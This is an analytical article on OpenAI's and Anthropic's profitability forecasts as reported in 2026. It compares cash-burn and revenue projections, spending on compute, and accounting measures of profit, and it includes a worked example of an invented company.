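# OpenAI's and Anthropic's paths to profitability as reported in February 2026

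## The reports and the financial terms behind them

In February 2026 the technology press reported that OpenAI did not expect to take in more cash than it spent until 2030, and that Anthropic aimed to break even as early as 2028. Both companies build large AI models and sell access to them, and both had so far spent far more than they earned. The dates came from forecasts the companies had prepared for investors, which reporters had obtained. The news site The Decoder compared the two in *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

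OpenAI is the better known of the two. About 910 million people a week were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, most of them without paying, and consumers who did pay brought in the largest part of its revenue. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI after a feud with that company's head, Sam Altman. Anthropic's Claude models are especially popular with programmers, and businesses accounted for about 80% of its sales in late 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's president said that most of its revenue now came from businesses too, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

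### Where the dates came from

The reporting began in November 2025 with The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI*, which drew on documents that both companies had shown to investors that summer. Anthropic expected to break even for the first time in 2028. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year and a profit in 2030.

The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies, then obtained newer forecasts. On 27 January 2026 it reported that Anthropic had raised its sales forecast for the year to as much as $18 billion. Anthropic's costs were growing even faster, so it now expected to become cash-flow positive in 2028 instead of 2027. Reuters repeated the sales figures the same day but said it could not immediately verify them (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*).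 In February, The Information reported that OpenAI now forecast about 27% more revenue over five years than before, more than twice the cash burn, and $665 billion of spending on training and running its models through 2030.

In November the Journal gave 2028 as Anthropic's date, but two months later The Information described 2028 as a delay of a year. The two newsrooms were probably looking at different forecasts. The Journal used Anthropic's base case, the projection a company treats as most probable, whereas a market-news article, *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!*, describes the January figures as Anthropic's most optimistic ones. If so, the optimistic date slipped to 2028, which was already the base-case date. It is unclear whether the base case then changed, but if higher costs pushed back the optimistic date, they may well have pushed back the base case too. "As early as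 2028" is therefore best read as the earliest date, not necessarily the most probable one.

On 20 February, CNBC reported that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 and about $600 billion of spending by then on compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres). Reuters and Bloomberg followed the same day. *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (Babu and Rooprai, 2026), for Reuters, and *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), for Bloomberg, each relied on one unnamed source, possibly the same person. Neither article gives a year for positive cash flow. The 2030 date therefore depends on the forecasts that The Information saw, with the Journal's older set as further support.

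That is decent evidence of what the companies told investors, but much weaker evidence of what will happen, because nobody can audit revenue for 2030 the way they can audit last year's. Both companies also had reasons to make the later years look good. OpenAI was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion, and bankers thought Anthropic might go public before the end of the year. The unflattering numbers, such as the extra $111 billion of cash burn, are easier to believe because a company trying to impress investors would have little reason to invent them.

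More reliable documents exist for the companies' past results. The writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Even so, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the regulator has not passed judgement on its accuracy.

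OpenAI's cash burn in 2025, the amount by which cash going out exceeded cash coming in, was $8 billion. In February, Babu and Rooprai mistakenly wrote that the company took in $13 billion that year and "spent" $8 billion, which would imply a profit of $5 billion. By Zitron's account, OpenAI's total costs for the year were about $34 billion.

### How an AI company earns and spends

Most of the companies' revenue comes from subscriptions and pay-per-use sales. Subscribers, including employers buying for thousands of staff, pay a fixed monthly price. Software developers usually pay by use. Their programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and the bill grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Heavy use by subscribers reduces profit, unless the company limits it, because it raises the cost of serving them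 but not the price they pay. Developers' payments rise along with that cost. OpenAI added advertising to ChatGPT in February 2026.

With sales growing this fast, executives like to quote run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with revenue of $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if its revenue for the whole year was only $5 billion. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025. Its revenue for that year was about $13 billion.

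The largest expense is compute, which companies use for training and inference. Training means building a model. The company runs many chips for weeks or months and pays for them before the model has earned anything. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Each answer costs a little, so the bill grows with use, including use of the free version.

Training takes the larger share. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's February forecast assigned it nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion, or about 66%. *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!* reports that Anthropic planned to spend $12 billion on training and roughly $7 billion on running models in 2026, or 63% on training. OpenAI's actual charges from Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, were split similarly in 2025. It booked $10.59 billion as research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $6.05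 billion as the cost of serving customers. Research and development made up 64% of these charges, but they cover only one supplier, and the category may also include experiments that never became a product.

So well over half of the compute bill is for something other than answering today's customers. A company in this position can earn a healthy margin on every sale and still lose billions. An investor's view of the business depends heavily on whether the training spending is optional. If the company could cut it at will, the losses are a choice, like building a second factory, but if customers would leave within months for a rival's newer model, training is closer to a necessary running expense such as rent.

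The rest goes on marketing, equipment, and staff, whom both companies pay partly in shares. They rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and reserve much of it through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent compute in future years. A company can cancel some of these contracts but has to pay for others whether or not it uses the chips.

### One company, several results

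An invented company, Modelco, shows how the main measures of profit can differ. Modelco sells subscriptions to a chatbot. It rents all its chips in its first year, then buys some for $100 million at the start of the second and expects them to last five years. For simplicity, it pays no interest or tax.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Inference | −40 | −80 |
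| **Left after serving customers** | **60** | **120** |
| Training | −40 | −50 |
| Staff and other running costs | −30 | −40 |
| One-fifth of the price of the chips | 0 | −20 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **−10** | **+10** |
| Pay in shares, added back | +15 | +15 |
| One-fifth of the price of the chips, added back | 0 | +20 |
| Increase in customers' advance payments | +20 | 0 |
| Full price of the chips | 0 | −100 |
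| **Free cash flow** | **+25** | **−55** |
| Operating profit or loss, again | −10 | +10 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −50 | 0 |
| **Net profit or loss** | **−60** | **+10** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mainly inference. Modelco's gross margin is 60% in both years. Gross margin excludes training costs, so a good one is only weak evidence that an AI company makes money.

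Operating profit or loss is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including training, before interest, tax and changes in the value of securities. Modelco has an operating loss of $10 million in its first year. Many companies also publish an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out items such as pay in shares and gives the resulting profit or loss as a share of revenue. Modelco paid its staff $15 million in shares, so leaving that out turns the loss into an adjusted profit of $5 million, a margin of 5%.

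Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings. Modelco's is $25 million in the first year, despite its operating loss. Pay in shares uses no cash, although it reduces existing owners' share of the company. Customers have also paid $20 million in advance for the following year, which does not count as revenue until Modelco provides the service. In the second year, Modelco makes an operating profit of $10 million but has a cash burn, or negative free cash flow, of $55 million, which savings or new funding have to cover. This is because Modelco pays the full price of its chips upfront, while the accounts spread it over five years.

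Net profit or loss counts everything, including interest, tax and changes in the value of securities. Modelco had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. When its shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat the rise in the notes' value as a loss for Modelco. As a result, Modelco ended its first year with a net loss of $60 million.

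Break-even is the point where income covers costs, and reporters use the word for both operating profit and cash flow. A company is cash-flow positive when its free cash flow is above zero over a given period, but it may not stay positive in later periods. Modelco breaks even on cash flow in the first year, before its cash flow turns negative again, and on operating profit in the second.

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 closely resemble Modelco's first year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion by subtracting $482 million for equipment from $3.93 billion in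 operating cash flow. OpenAI's measures for 2025 are all negative, but they also differ widely. It burned $8 billion in cash, while Zitron's figures show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Unpaid bills are one reason losses can exceed cash burn, since they count as costs immediately but use cash only when paid, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

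The February dates, 2030 for OpenAI and 2028 for Anthropic, both refer to cash flow, so they can be compared directly. The Decoder wrote "breakeven" for Anthropic, but The Information's January article says "cash flow positive". The Wall Street Journal's earlier report used "break even" for Anthropic without naming a measure, and compared it with both an operating loss and a cash burn for OpenAI, so its measure is less clear.

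Whether Anthropic is already profitable also depends on the measure. Williams (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, while Mowshowitz (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the same quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The cash forecast covered whole years, so half a year of positive cash flow is not enough to confirm or refute it. Tully reports that Anthropic has also begun to buy some of its own chips, and buying chips is what turned Modelco's second year from a cash surplus into a cash burn.

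## The two forecasts, year by year

OpenAI's February forecast was at least its third in about a year. Each forecast projected more cash burn before the first year of positive free cash flow than the previous one. The Decoder listed all three, using The Information's figures. In the table, a minus sign marks cash burn and a plus sign marks positive free cash flow. The last two rows sum the yearly figures.

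| $ billion | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| **Total, 2026–2030** | **+14** | **−69** | **−179** |
| Years of cash burn only | −39 | −107 | −218 |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in $14 billion more than it spent over the five years from 2026 to 2030. By February 2026 it expected to spend $179 billion more than it took in.

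The Information put the latest increase in forecast cash burn at $111 billion. The five-year totals differ by $110 billion, and rounding could explain the $1 billion discrepancy. But counting only the years of cash burn gives an increase of exactly $111 billion and a new total just over double the old one, which also fits The Information's report that the burn had more than doubled. The reporters probably left the 2030 surplus out of their sum.

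The yearly figures for the autumn revision are also close to the reported totals. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025) gave an increase of $80 billion over the previous forecast. The autumn figures, including $9 billion of burn for 2025, total $116 billion through 2029. The early figures, including $7 billion for 2025, total $34 billion after subtracting the 2029 surplus, so the difference is $82 billion.

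The table's $12 billion entry for 2029 is less certain than the others. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* reports that OpenAI originally expected about $2 billion that year. But the autumn increase would then have been only about $72 billion, so $12 billion is more likely to be right.

OpenAI's forecast of free cash flow for 2030 stayed at about $40 billion in all three versions, but its forecasts for the years before that got much worse. The first positive year moved from 2029 to 2030. In the February version, free cash flow improves by $90 billion in a single year, from −$51 billion to +$39 billion, whereas the largest one-year improvement in the early version was $29 billion. If costs in 2030 matched the forecast but revenue came in 14% below the expected $280 billion, the surplus would disappear.

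For anyone funding OpenAI, the $218 billion matters more than the $179 billion, because a surplus in 2030 cannot pay bills due in 2028. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash, so on the February figures it would need to raise roughly another $178 billion by the end of 2029, even if it spent all of that cash.

Fortune (2025) noted in November that OpenAI had drawn up the autumn figures before signing its most recent computing deals and would probably spend more than they suggested. Three months later, OpenAI's forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2029 had doubled.

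### More revenue, but later

OpenAI raised its revenue forecast along with its forecast of cash burn. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* lists the autumn revenue forecast as $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, about $100 billion in 2028, $145 billion in 2029 and about $200 billion in 2030, or $535 billion over five years. The February forecast was $30 billion in 2026, about $62 billion in 2027 and more than $280 billion in 2030. Its five-year total was about 27% higher than the autumn one, which works out to about $680 billion.

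OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by roughly $145 billion, but only about $2 billion of the increase falls in 2026 and 2027. It raised its cash burn forecast for those two years by $30 billion. Investors in early 2026 were being asked to cover costs that had already begun to rise, in return for sales that OpenAI expected in 2028 or later.

CNBC reported the 2030 revenue figure and The Information reported the cash-burn figures, but they almost certainly belong to the same forecast. The Decoder's February article gives separate 2030 revenue figures for consumers, businesses, developers, and hardware and other new products, and they add up to $282.5 billion.

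OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 75% a year to go from $30 billion to $280 billion in four years. That is slower than in 2025, when its revenue more than tripled, but the rate would be hard to keep up once the company is large. In the last year or two of the forecast, 75% growth would mean adding about $100 billion in sales a year.

### Four figures for spending on compute

Four large figures for OpenAI's spending have circulated, and reporters have sometimes confused them with one another or with cash burn.

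| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 2025 | Infrastructure with a capacity of 30 gigawatts, over "the coming years" |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Compute through 2030 |
| $665 billion | February 2026 | Training and running models through 2030 |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The $665 billion is OpenAI's planned spending, and the company expects to cover most of it from revenue. The most common mistake is to call it cash burn. The Decoder's February article describes the figure correctly in its main text, but the summary at the top calls it "a cumulative cash burn of $665 billion", which is more than three times the burn OpenAI forecasts.

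The cash OpenAI pays out roughly equals its revenue plus its cash burn, if customers pay at about the time OpenAI records the revenue. In the February figures, revenue over five years is $680 billion and cash burn is $179 billion, so OpenAI would pay out about $860 billion. Training and running models would take $665 billion of that, leaving roughly $195 billion for staff, marketing and everything else. If $665 billion were the cash burn, OpenAI would have to pay out more than $1.3 trillion.

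The $600 billion figure became public in the same month. Babu and Rooprai describe it as "total compute spend through 2030", which sounds like the same spending as the $665 billion but is about 10% lower. The $665 billion for training and running models may include costs besides compute, such as buying data, or the $600 billion may be a rounded target and the $665 billion a detailed forecast. Either way, both figures describe the same plan, so adding them together would count the same spending twice.

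The $1.4 trillion is harder to compare. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had committed to spending that much to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would use as much power as roughly 25 million American homes. The $600 billion that Ghaffary also reported is less than half that, but the larger figure had no end date, so some of the difference may be spending that falls after 2030. It is also unclear whether all of the $1.4 trillion was going to be OpenAI's own money, since other companies build and own many of the data centres it uses. OpenAI probably scaled back its plans, but by less than $800 billion.

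### OpenAI's later versions

Any retreat by OpenAI in February was brief. In May 2026 it projected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion for 2026 to 2030. It lowered this to $278 billion in a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal. The Financial Times obtained the presentation and reported the figure in September. The presentation also projected $350 billion of revenue in 2030 and $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure.

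OpenAI's July forecast of $278 billion in cash burn over five years was almost $100 billion higher than February's $179 billion. If the July figure leaves out any surplus in 2030, the matching February figure is $218 billion, and the increase is still $60 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, objected to the alarm over the July figure because it was about $27 billion lower than the company's May estimate. That is true, but comparing July with May rather than February makes the forecast look better.

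The revenue total for the July version comes from 鲍, in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which gives about $840 billion for the five years. With that, the last three versions for which five-year figures are available look like this:

| $ billion, 2026–2030 | Autumn 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 535 | about 680 | about 840 |
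| Net cash burn | 69 | 179 | 278 |
| Total paid out (revenue plus burn) | 604 | about 860 | about 1,120 |
| Revenue in 2030 alone | 200 | over 280 | 350 |

In each revision, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast but raised its planned spending by more, so its cash burn kept growing. For every extra dollar of revenue it expected, it planned to spend about $1.75 more in the February revision and about $1.60 more in the July one.

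The July figures for compute spending and cash burn are both higher than February's. Stan describes compute spending as rising while cash burn fell, and attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, but that compares compute spending with February and cash burn with May. The July totals balance without help from partners, because $1,120 billion is enough to pay for $856 billion of compute and infrastructure and leave more than $260 billion for other costs. Partners do carry a good deal of the construction cost, which affects who loses money if demand disappoints.

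The July figure of $856 billion is 43% higher than the $600 billion target OpenAI gave investors in February and 29% higher than the $665 billion. Stan cautions that the February target was for "compute" and the July one for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. A Wallstreetcn headline of 10 September, which put OpenAI's compute spending by 2030 at $750 billion, gives this some support. If that figure leaves out infrastructure, about $100 billion of the $856 billion is infrastructure, close to the nearly $100 billion that the autumn 2025 forecast set aside for OpenAI's own data centres and chips. Even so, $750 billion is 25% more than the February target.

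The newest figures are from December 2026. Dina reports, again citing The Information, that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. That implies an earlier 2026 forecast of $25 billion, which matches the February figure. The 2027 forecast has fallen from $57 billion to $40 billion. The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion in February to $85 billion, so on these figures OpenAI mainly expects to burn the cash sooner.

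That conclusion depends heavily on 2027. OpenAI now expects revenue to triple that year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion, up from the $62 billion it forecast in February. It expects total payments to rise from about $80 billion to about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and payments went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. That is an upper estimate, because OpenAI may be able to cut some spending then. The 2027 forecast has improved since February entirely because of higher expected revenue, as planned payments for that year have risen by about $26 billion.

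It is unclear whether OpenAI still expects positive cash flow in 2030, as forecast in February. It has neither publicly confirmed nor withdrawn that date, and the figures that became public later are either five-year totals or cover only 2026 and 2027. Subtracting the latest $85 billion for those two years from July's five-year total of $278 billion leaves about $193 billion of net cash burn for 2028 to 2030, twice the $97 billion in the February forecast. If OpenAI still generated $39 billion in 2030, it would have to burn about $232 billion in 2028 and 2029, compared with $136 billion in the February forecast. That is possible, and the higher revenue forecast for 2030 makes a surplus that year more plausible. But burning about $64 billion in each of the three years would produce the same total. The December figures may also belong to a new forecast with a different five-year total.

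OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and 鲍 writes that at its current pace the company expects to use this up as early as 2028. Adding the $40 billion it already had gives $162 billion. In the February forecast, it burns $167 billion by the end of 2028, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

### Anthropic's versions

Anthropic's forecasts changed in much the same way, on a smaller scale. Fewer of its figures are public, and most are best cases. A dash in the table means no figure is available.

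| $ billion | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue in 2026 | – | 15.2 | 18 |
| Revenue in 2027 | 34.5 (base case 12) | 38.9 | 55 |
| Revenue in 2028 | – | 70 | – |
| Revenue in 2029 | – | – | 148 |
| Free cash flow in 2027 | no more burn | +3 | negative |
| Free cash flow in 2028 | – | +17 | +2.2 |

Only the early forecast has both a base case and a best case for the same year's revenue. Nair and Dey, in *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*, reported for Reuters that the company expected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its base case and $34.5 billion in its best case. Anthropic had burned $5.6 billion in 2024 and expected to burn $3 billion in 2025 and to stop burning cash in 2027.

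That summer, Anthropic raised what The Information called its "most optimistic growth forecasts" by about 13% to 28% over three years. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives the yearly revenue figures. Its 2027 figure rose 13%, from $34.5 billion to $38.9 billion, which matches the increase in the best case. TipRanks' *Anthropic Raises Its 2028 Revenue and Cash Flow Guidance to Staggering Amounts* also reports free cash flow of $3 billion for 2027 and describes $17 billion for 2028 as only a possibility. At that point, Anthropic's best case put positive free cash flow three years before OpenAI's date.

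In the less optimistic base case from the same summer, Anthropic would still burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027 before breaking even in 2028, according to figures published by The Wall Street Journal.

According to *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy!*, Anthropic presented the next version of its forecast at an internal meeting in December 2025, and the press reported it in January. Forecast revenue was 18% higher for 2026 and 41% higher for 2027 than in the summer version, but expected free cash flow for 2028 had fallen from $17 billion to $2.2 billion because of the rising costs that The Information reported. For 2026, Anthropic planned to spend $19 billion on training and running its models, which was $1 billion more than its best-case revenue and did not include staff pay.

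The $2.2 billion, which was still the best case, is a very small margin. It would be only 4% of the year's sales even if revenue did not grow after 2027. A slightly weaker year, or one more large training run, would move the first positive year to 2029. OpenAI's February forecast depends on an enormous improvement in one year, but it ends with a surplus of $39 billion, so a small miss would not change its first positive year.

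For this reason, comparing 2028 with 2030 probably makes Anthropic's lead look more certain than it was in early 2026. The Decoder's February article does not label OpenAI's projections as a best case or a base case. If they were a base case, the usual comparison sets Anthropic's optimistic forecast against what OpenAI expected. The revenue comparison was also uneven. The January report had Anthropic reaching $148 billion in 2029, about $3 billion more than OpenAI. But the OpenAI figure, $145 billion, came from the autumn forecast, which OpenAI replaced with a higher one a few weeks later.

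No newer multi-year forecast from Anthropic appears to have become public, but the company gave investors a short-term one during a funding round in the spring of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* reports that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, and warned that it might not stay profitable. Its October prospectus does not appear to include a longer forecast. Companies seldom put one in a prospectus, because investors can sue over misleading statements there.

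The January forecast is still the latest source for Anthropic's 2028 date, but its figures for 2026 are far out of date. The research firm Sacra, citing the prospectus, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, almost double the January best case for the whole year and close to the best case that Anthropic gave for 2027 in early 2025. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, before spending on equipment. Unless that spending is very large or the last quarter is poor, Anthropic will be cash-flow positive in 2026, two years earlier than the January forecast.

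## OpenAI's case for spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI's executives say that the company loses money because it buys compute before it has the customers to pay for it, and that waiting would cost more. Finance chief Sarah Friar made the argument most fully in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), published in January, a month before the forecasts leaked. Altman had already defended the spending in posts and interviews in autumn 2025.

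OpenAI argues that a lack of compute limits its revenue. New capacity takes years to arrive, so the company has to order it early, and it believes ordering too little would hurt more than ordering too much. The free version of ChatGPT also builds an audience that could later become paying customers, and better models give OpenAI new products to sell.

### Compute as the limit on revenue

Friar's evidence is a comparison of compute with annualised revenue. The last column divides one by the other.

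| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have made OpenAI grow faster. Altman went further in a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, calling more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". In December he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that "if we had double the compute, we'd be at double the revenue", as quoted in Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

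The long-term revenue forecast fits the same ratio. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI sent investors a memo in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030. At $10 billion per gigawatt, that would bring in $300 billion a year, close to the $280 billion OpenAI forecast in February. At $7 billion per gigawatt, the total would be only $210 billion.

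But if compute costs more than the revenue it brings in, doubling compute and revenue doubles the loss. In 2025 OpenAI's compute from Microsoft alone cost about $16.6 billion, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion. Announcing its funding round in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) argued that better products and more business customers would raise revenue per unit of compute, but by Friar's figures that ratio had barely changed in two years.

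### Ordering early and the cost of a shortage

Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance. In July 2026 she added, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, that models, products and demand change much faster than infrastructure. A company ordering capacity for 2028 therefore has to guess what customers will want then.

Altman thinks OpenAI is more likely to underestimate the computing capacity it needs than to overestimate it, and that underestimating would do more damage. He pointed to features OpenAI had delayed and to its rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given time (CIOL, 2025). Smith (2025) reported that OpenAI was also spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity to cover unforeseen demand.

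OpenAI ran short of capacity in 2025 because demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded expectations, so it bought more at short notice and paid higher prices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33% that year, against a target of 46%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, the difference comes to about $1.7 billion. The emergency purchases probably cost less than that, because other things are likely to have lowered the margin too. Even $1.7 billion is little compared with $100 billion of backup capacity, but the same 13-point shortfall would come to about $36 billion a year on revenue of $280 billion.

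Whether a shortage of capacity costs more than a surplus depends on the margin. At its 2025 margin of 33%, OpenAI spends 67 cents to earn a dollar. It loses 33 cents of profit if it lacks the capacity to earn that dollar, and 67 cents if it has the capacity but no customer. A surplus therefore costs about twice as much as a shortage of the same size, contrary to Altman's claim. The two cost the same at a 50% margin, and at 67%, the top of the range OpenAI expects in later years, a shortage would cost twice as much as a surplus.

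This calculation leaves out some points in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI can use idle chips for training, and Altman has suggested selling computing capacity to other companies. A customer it turns away may also leave for good, which would cost OpenAI several years of sales. But OpenAI would be most likely to have a large surplus of computing capacity if the whole industry had overbuilt, and spare capacity would then probably sell for very little.

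Friar says OpenAI limits the risk by renting from partners, keeping contracts flexible and releasing money in stages as demand appears. This partly conflicts with the need to commit years ahead. If OpenAI can wait for demand before paying, it takes little risk but may not get the capacity in time. How long it can wait depends on its contracts.

### Free users and new markets

ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying consumers in February 2026, about one in 18 of its weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The rest used compute but brought in little or no revenue. Friar plans for advertising and shopping to cover the cost of serving them. She also expects free users to bring in business customers, because people who use ChatGPT at home will want it at work.

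*The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026) reports that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. The increase is a good sign for loyalty, but it also makes those users more expensive to serve, so it helps OpenAI's finances only if revenue from advertising and upgrades grows at least as fast as that cost.

The free service also casts doubt on the claim that compute limits revenue. If paying customers were waiting for capacity, OpenAI could raise revenue immediately by giving them the chips that now serve free users. It may have made a reasonable bet that free users will be worth more later than the sales it gives up now, or there may not be many paying customers waiting.

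OpenAI also argues that better models could give it more to sell. Friar expects it to earn money from drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling, partly through licences and prices that depend on results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 million people used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, compared with about a billion users of ChatGPT. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he says the world will not have enough compute to meet all the demand.

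Altman gave a more theoretical version in an earlier post, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If that factor is ten, each step needs ten times the resources of the one before. Altman argued that the investment is still justified because the value to society grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases, so a tenfold increase in resources eventually brings more than a tenfold increase in value. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

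Altman does not measure that value, and OpenAI would not necessarily collect it. In the same post, he says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. When competitors cut prices together, most of the benefit goes to customers. If OpenAI had been collecting a rapidly growing share of the value, its revenue per gigawatt should have risen between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips also do more computing per gigawatt than older ones, so revenue per calculation probably fell.

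### Could OpenAI break even if it chose to?

Smith reports that in November 2025 Friar said OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. In December, according to Longport, Altman said OpenAI would have been profitable long ago if it had not kept increasing its spending on training. He expects inference to take up more of the company's compute as revenue grows, and eventually to pay for the training.

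Friar's claim is hard to believe if it refers to operating profit in 2025. Even if OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing for training or for serving customers, about $17.4 billion of its $34 billion in costs would have remained, which is still more than its revenue. To make a profit, it would also have needed deep cuts elsewhere.

The claim is more plausible for cash. OpenAI burned $8 billion, while Microsoft charged it $10.6 billion for research and development. If OpenAI had paid those charges in full that year, cutting them by about three-quarters would have eliminated the cash burn. But it had not paid all of Microsoft's charges by the end of December, so it would probably have needed a larger cut.

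OpenAI would then have had to keep its customers with few new models, which its experience in 2025 suggests would be difficult. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of that year, apparently because GPT-5 disappointed people, and that growth recovered after OpenAI released warmer-sounding successors.

In the February forecast, the shift Altman describes comes only after 2027. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, slightly more than it expected in revenue each year. For 2028 to 2030, the five-year totals imply that training would cost a little under 60% of revenue.

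### Tying spending to expected revenue

By February 2026, investors were worried that OpenAI's expansion was too large for the revenue it could expect. The company responded by lowering its planned compute spending to $600 billion and setting a firm end date of 2030. It presented the new plan as more closely tied to expected revenue growth, according to CNBC sources cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*.

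Part of the apparent cut came from counting fewer years, because Altman had spread the earlier $1.4 trillion over eight years, to about 2033, in his November post. OpenAI had not become much less ambitious, since it still aimed for the same 30 gigawatts in its April memo.

In the February figures, OpenAI planned to spend about 88 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue through 2030. In the July figures, the amount is 89 cents per dollar of revenue using the $750 billion reported for compute alone, or about $1.02 using the $856 billion total reported by Stan.

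OpenAI may well have kept its promise to tie spending to revenue, but the weakness is that it used its own revenue forecast. When it expects more revenue, it can plan proportionally more compute, and it has to sign many of the contracts before it knows whether the customers will come. Altman acknowledged in November that the plan required continued revenue growth and that "each doubling is a lot of work", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Agrees OpenAI Should Fail*. Growing revenue from $20 billion to $280 billion takes almost four doublings.

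### Does compute cause revenue?

Friar's table shows that compute and revenue grew together, but it has only three rows, and almost anything that tripled every year at OpenAI would fit them just as well. Revenue growth could also be driving the growth in compute. Friar writes that revenue pays for the next round of compute and that OpenAI releases money in response to signs of demand. A company that followed those rules would show the same pattern even if extra compute brought in no customers.

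A third possibility is that something else raised both compute and revenue. A popular model attracts customers as well as investors who will pay for chips, and some of those investors sell the chips. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* says critics see Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI as circular, because the money would come back to Nvidia as sales. Such deals can increase compute without new demand from users, but they do not explain OpenAI's revenue, which comes from customers.

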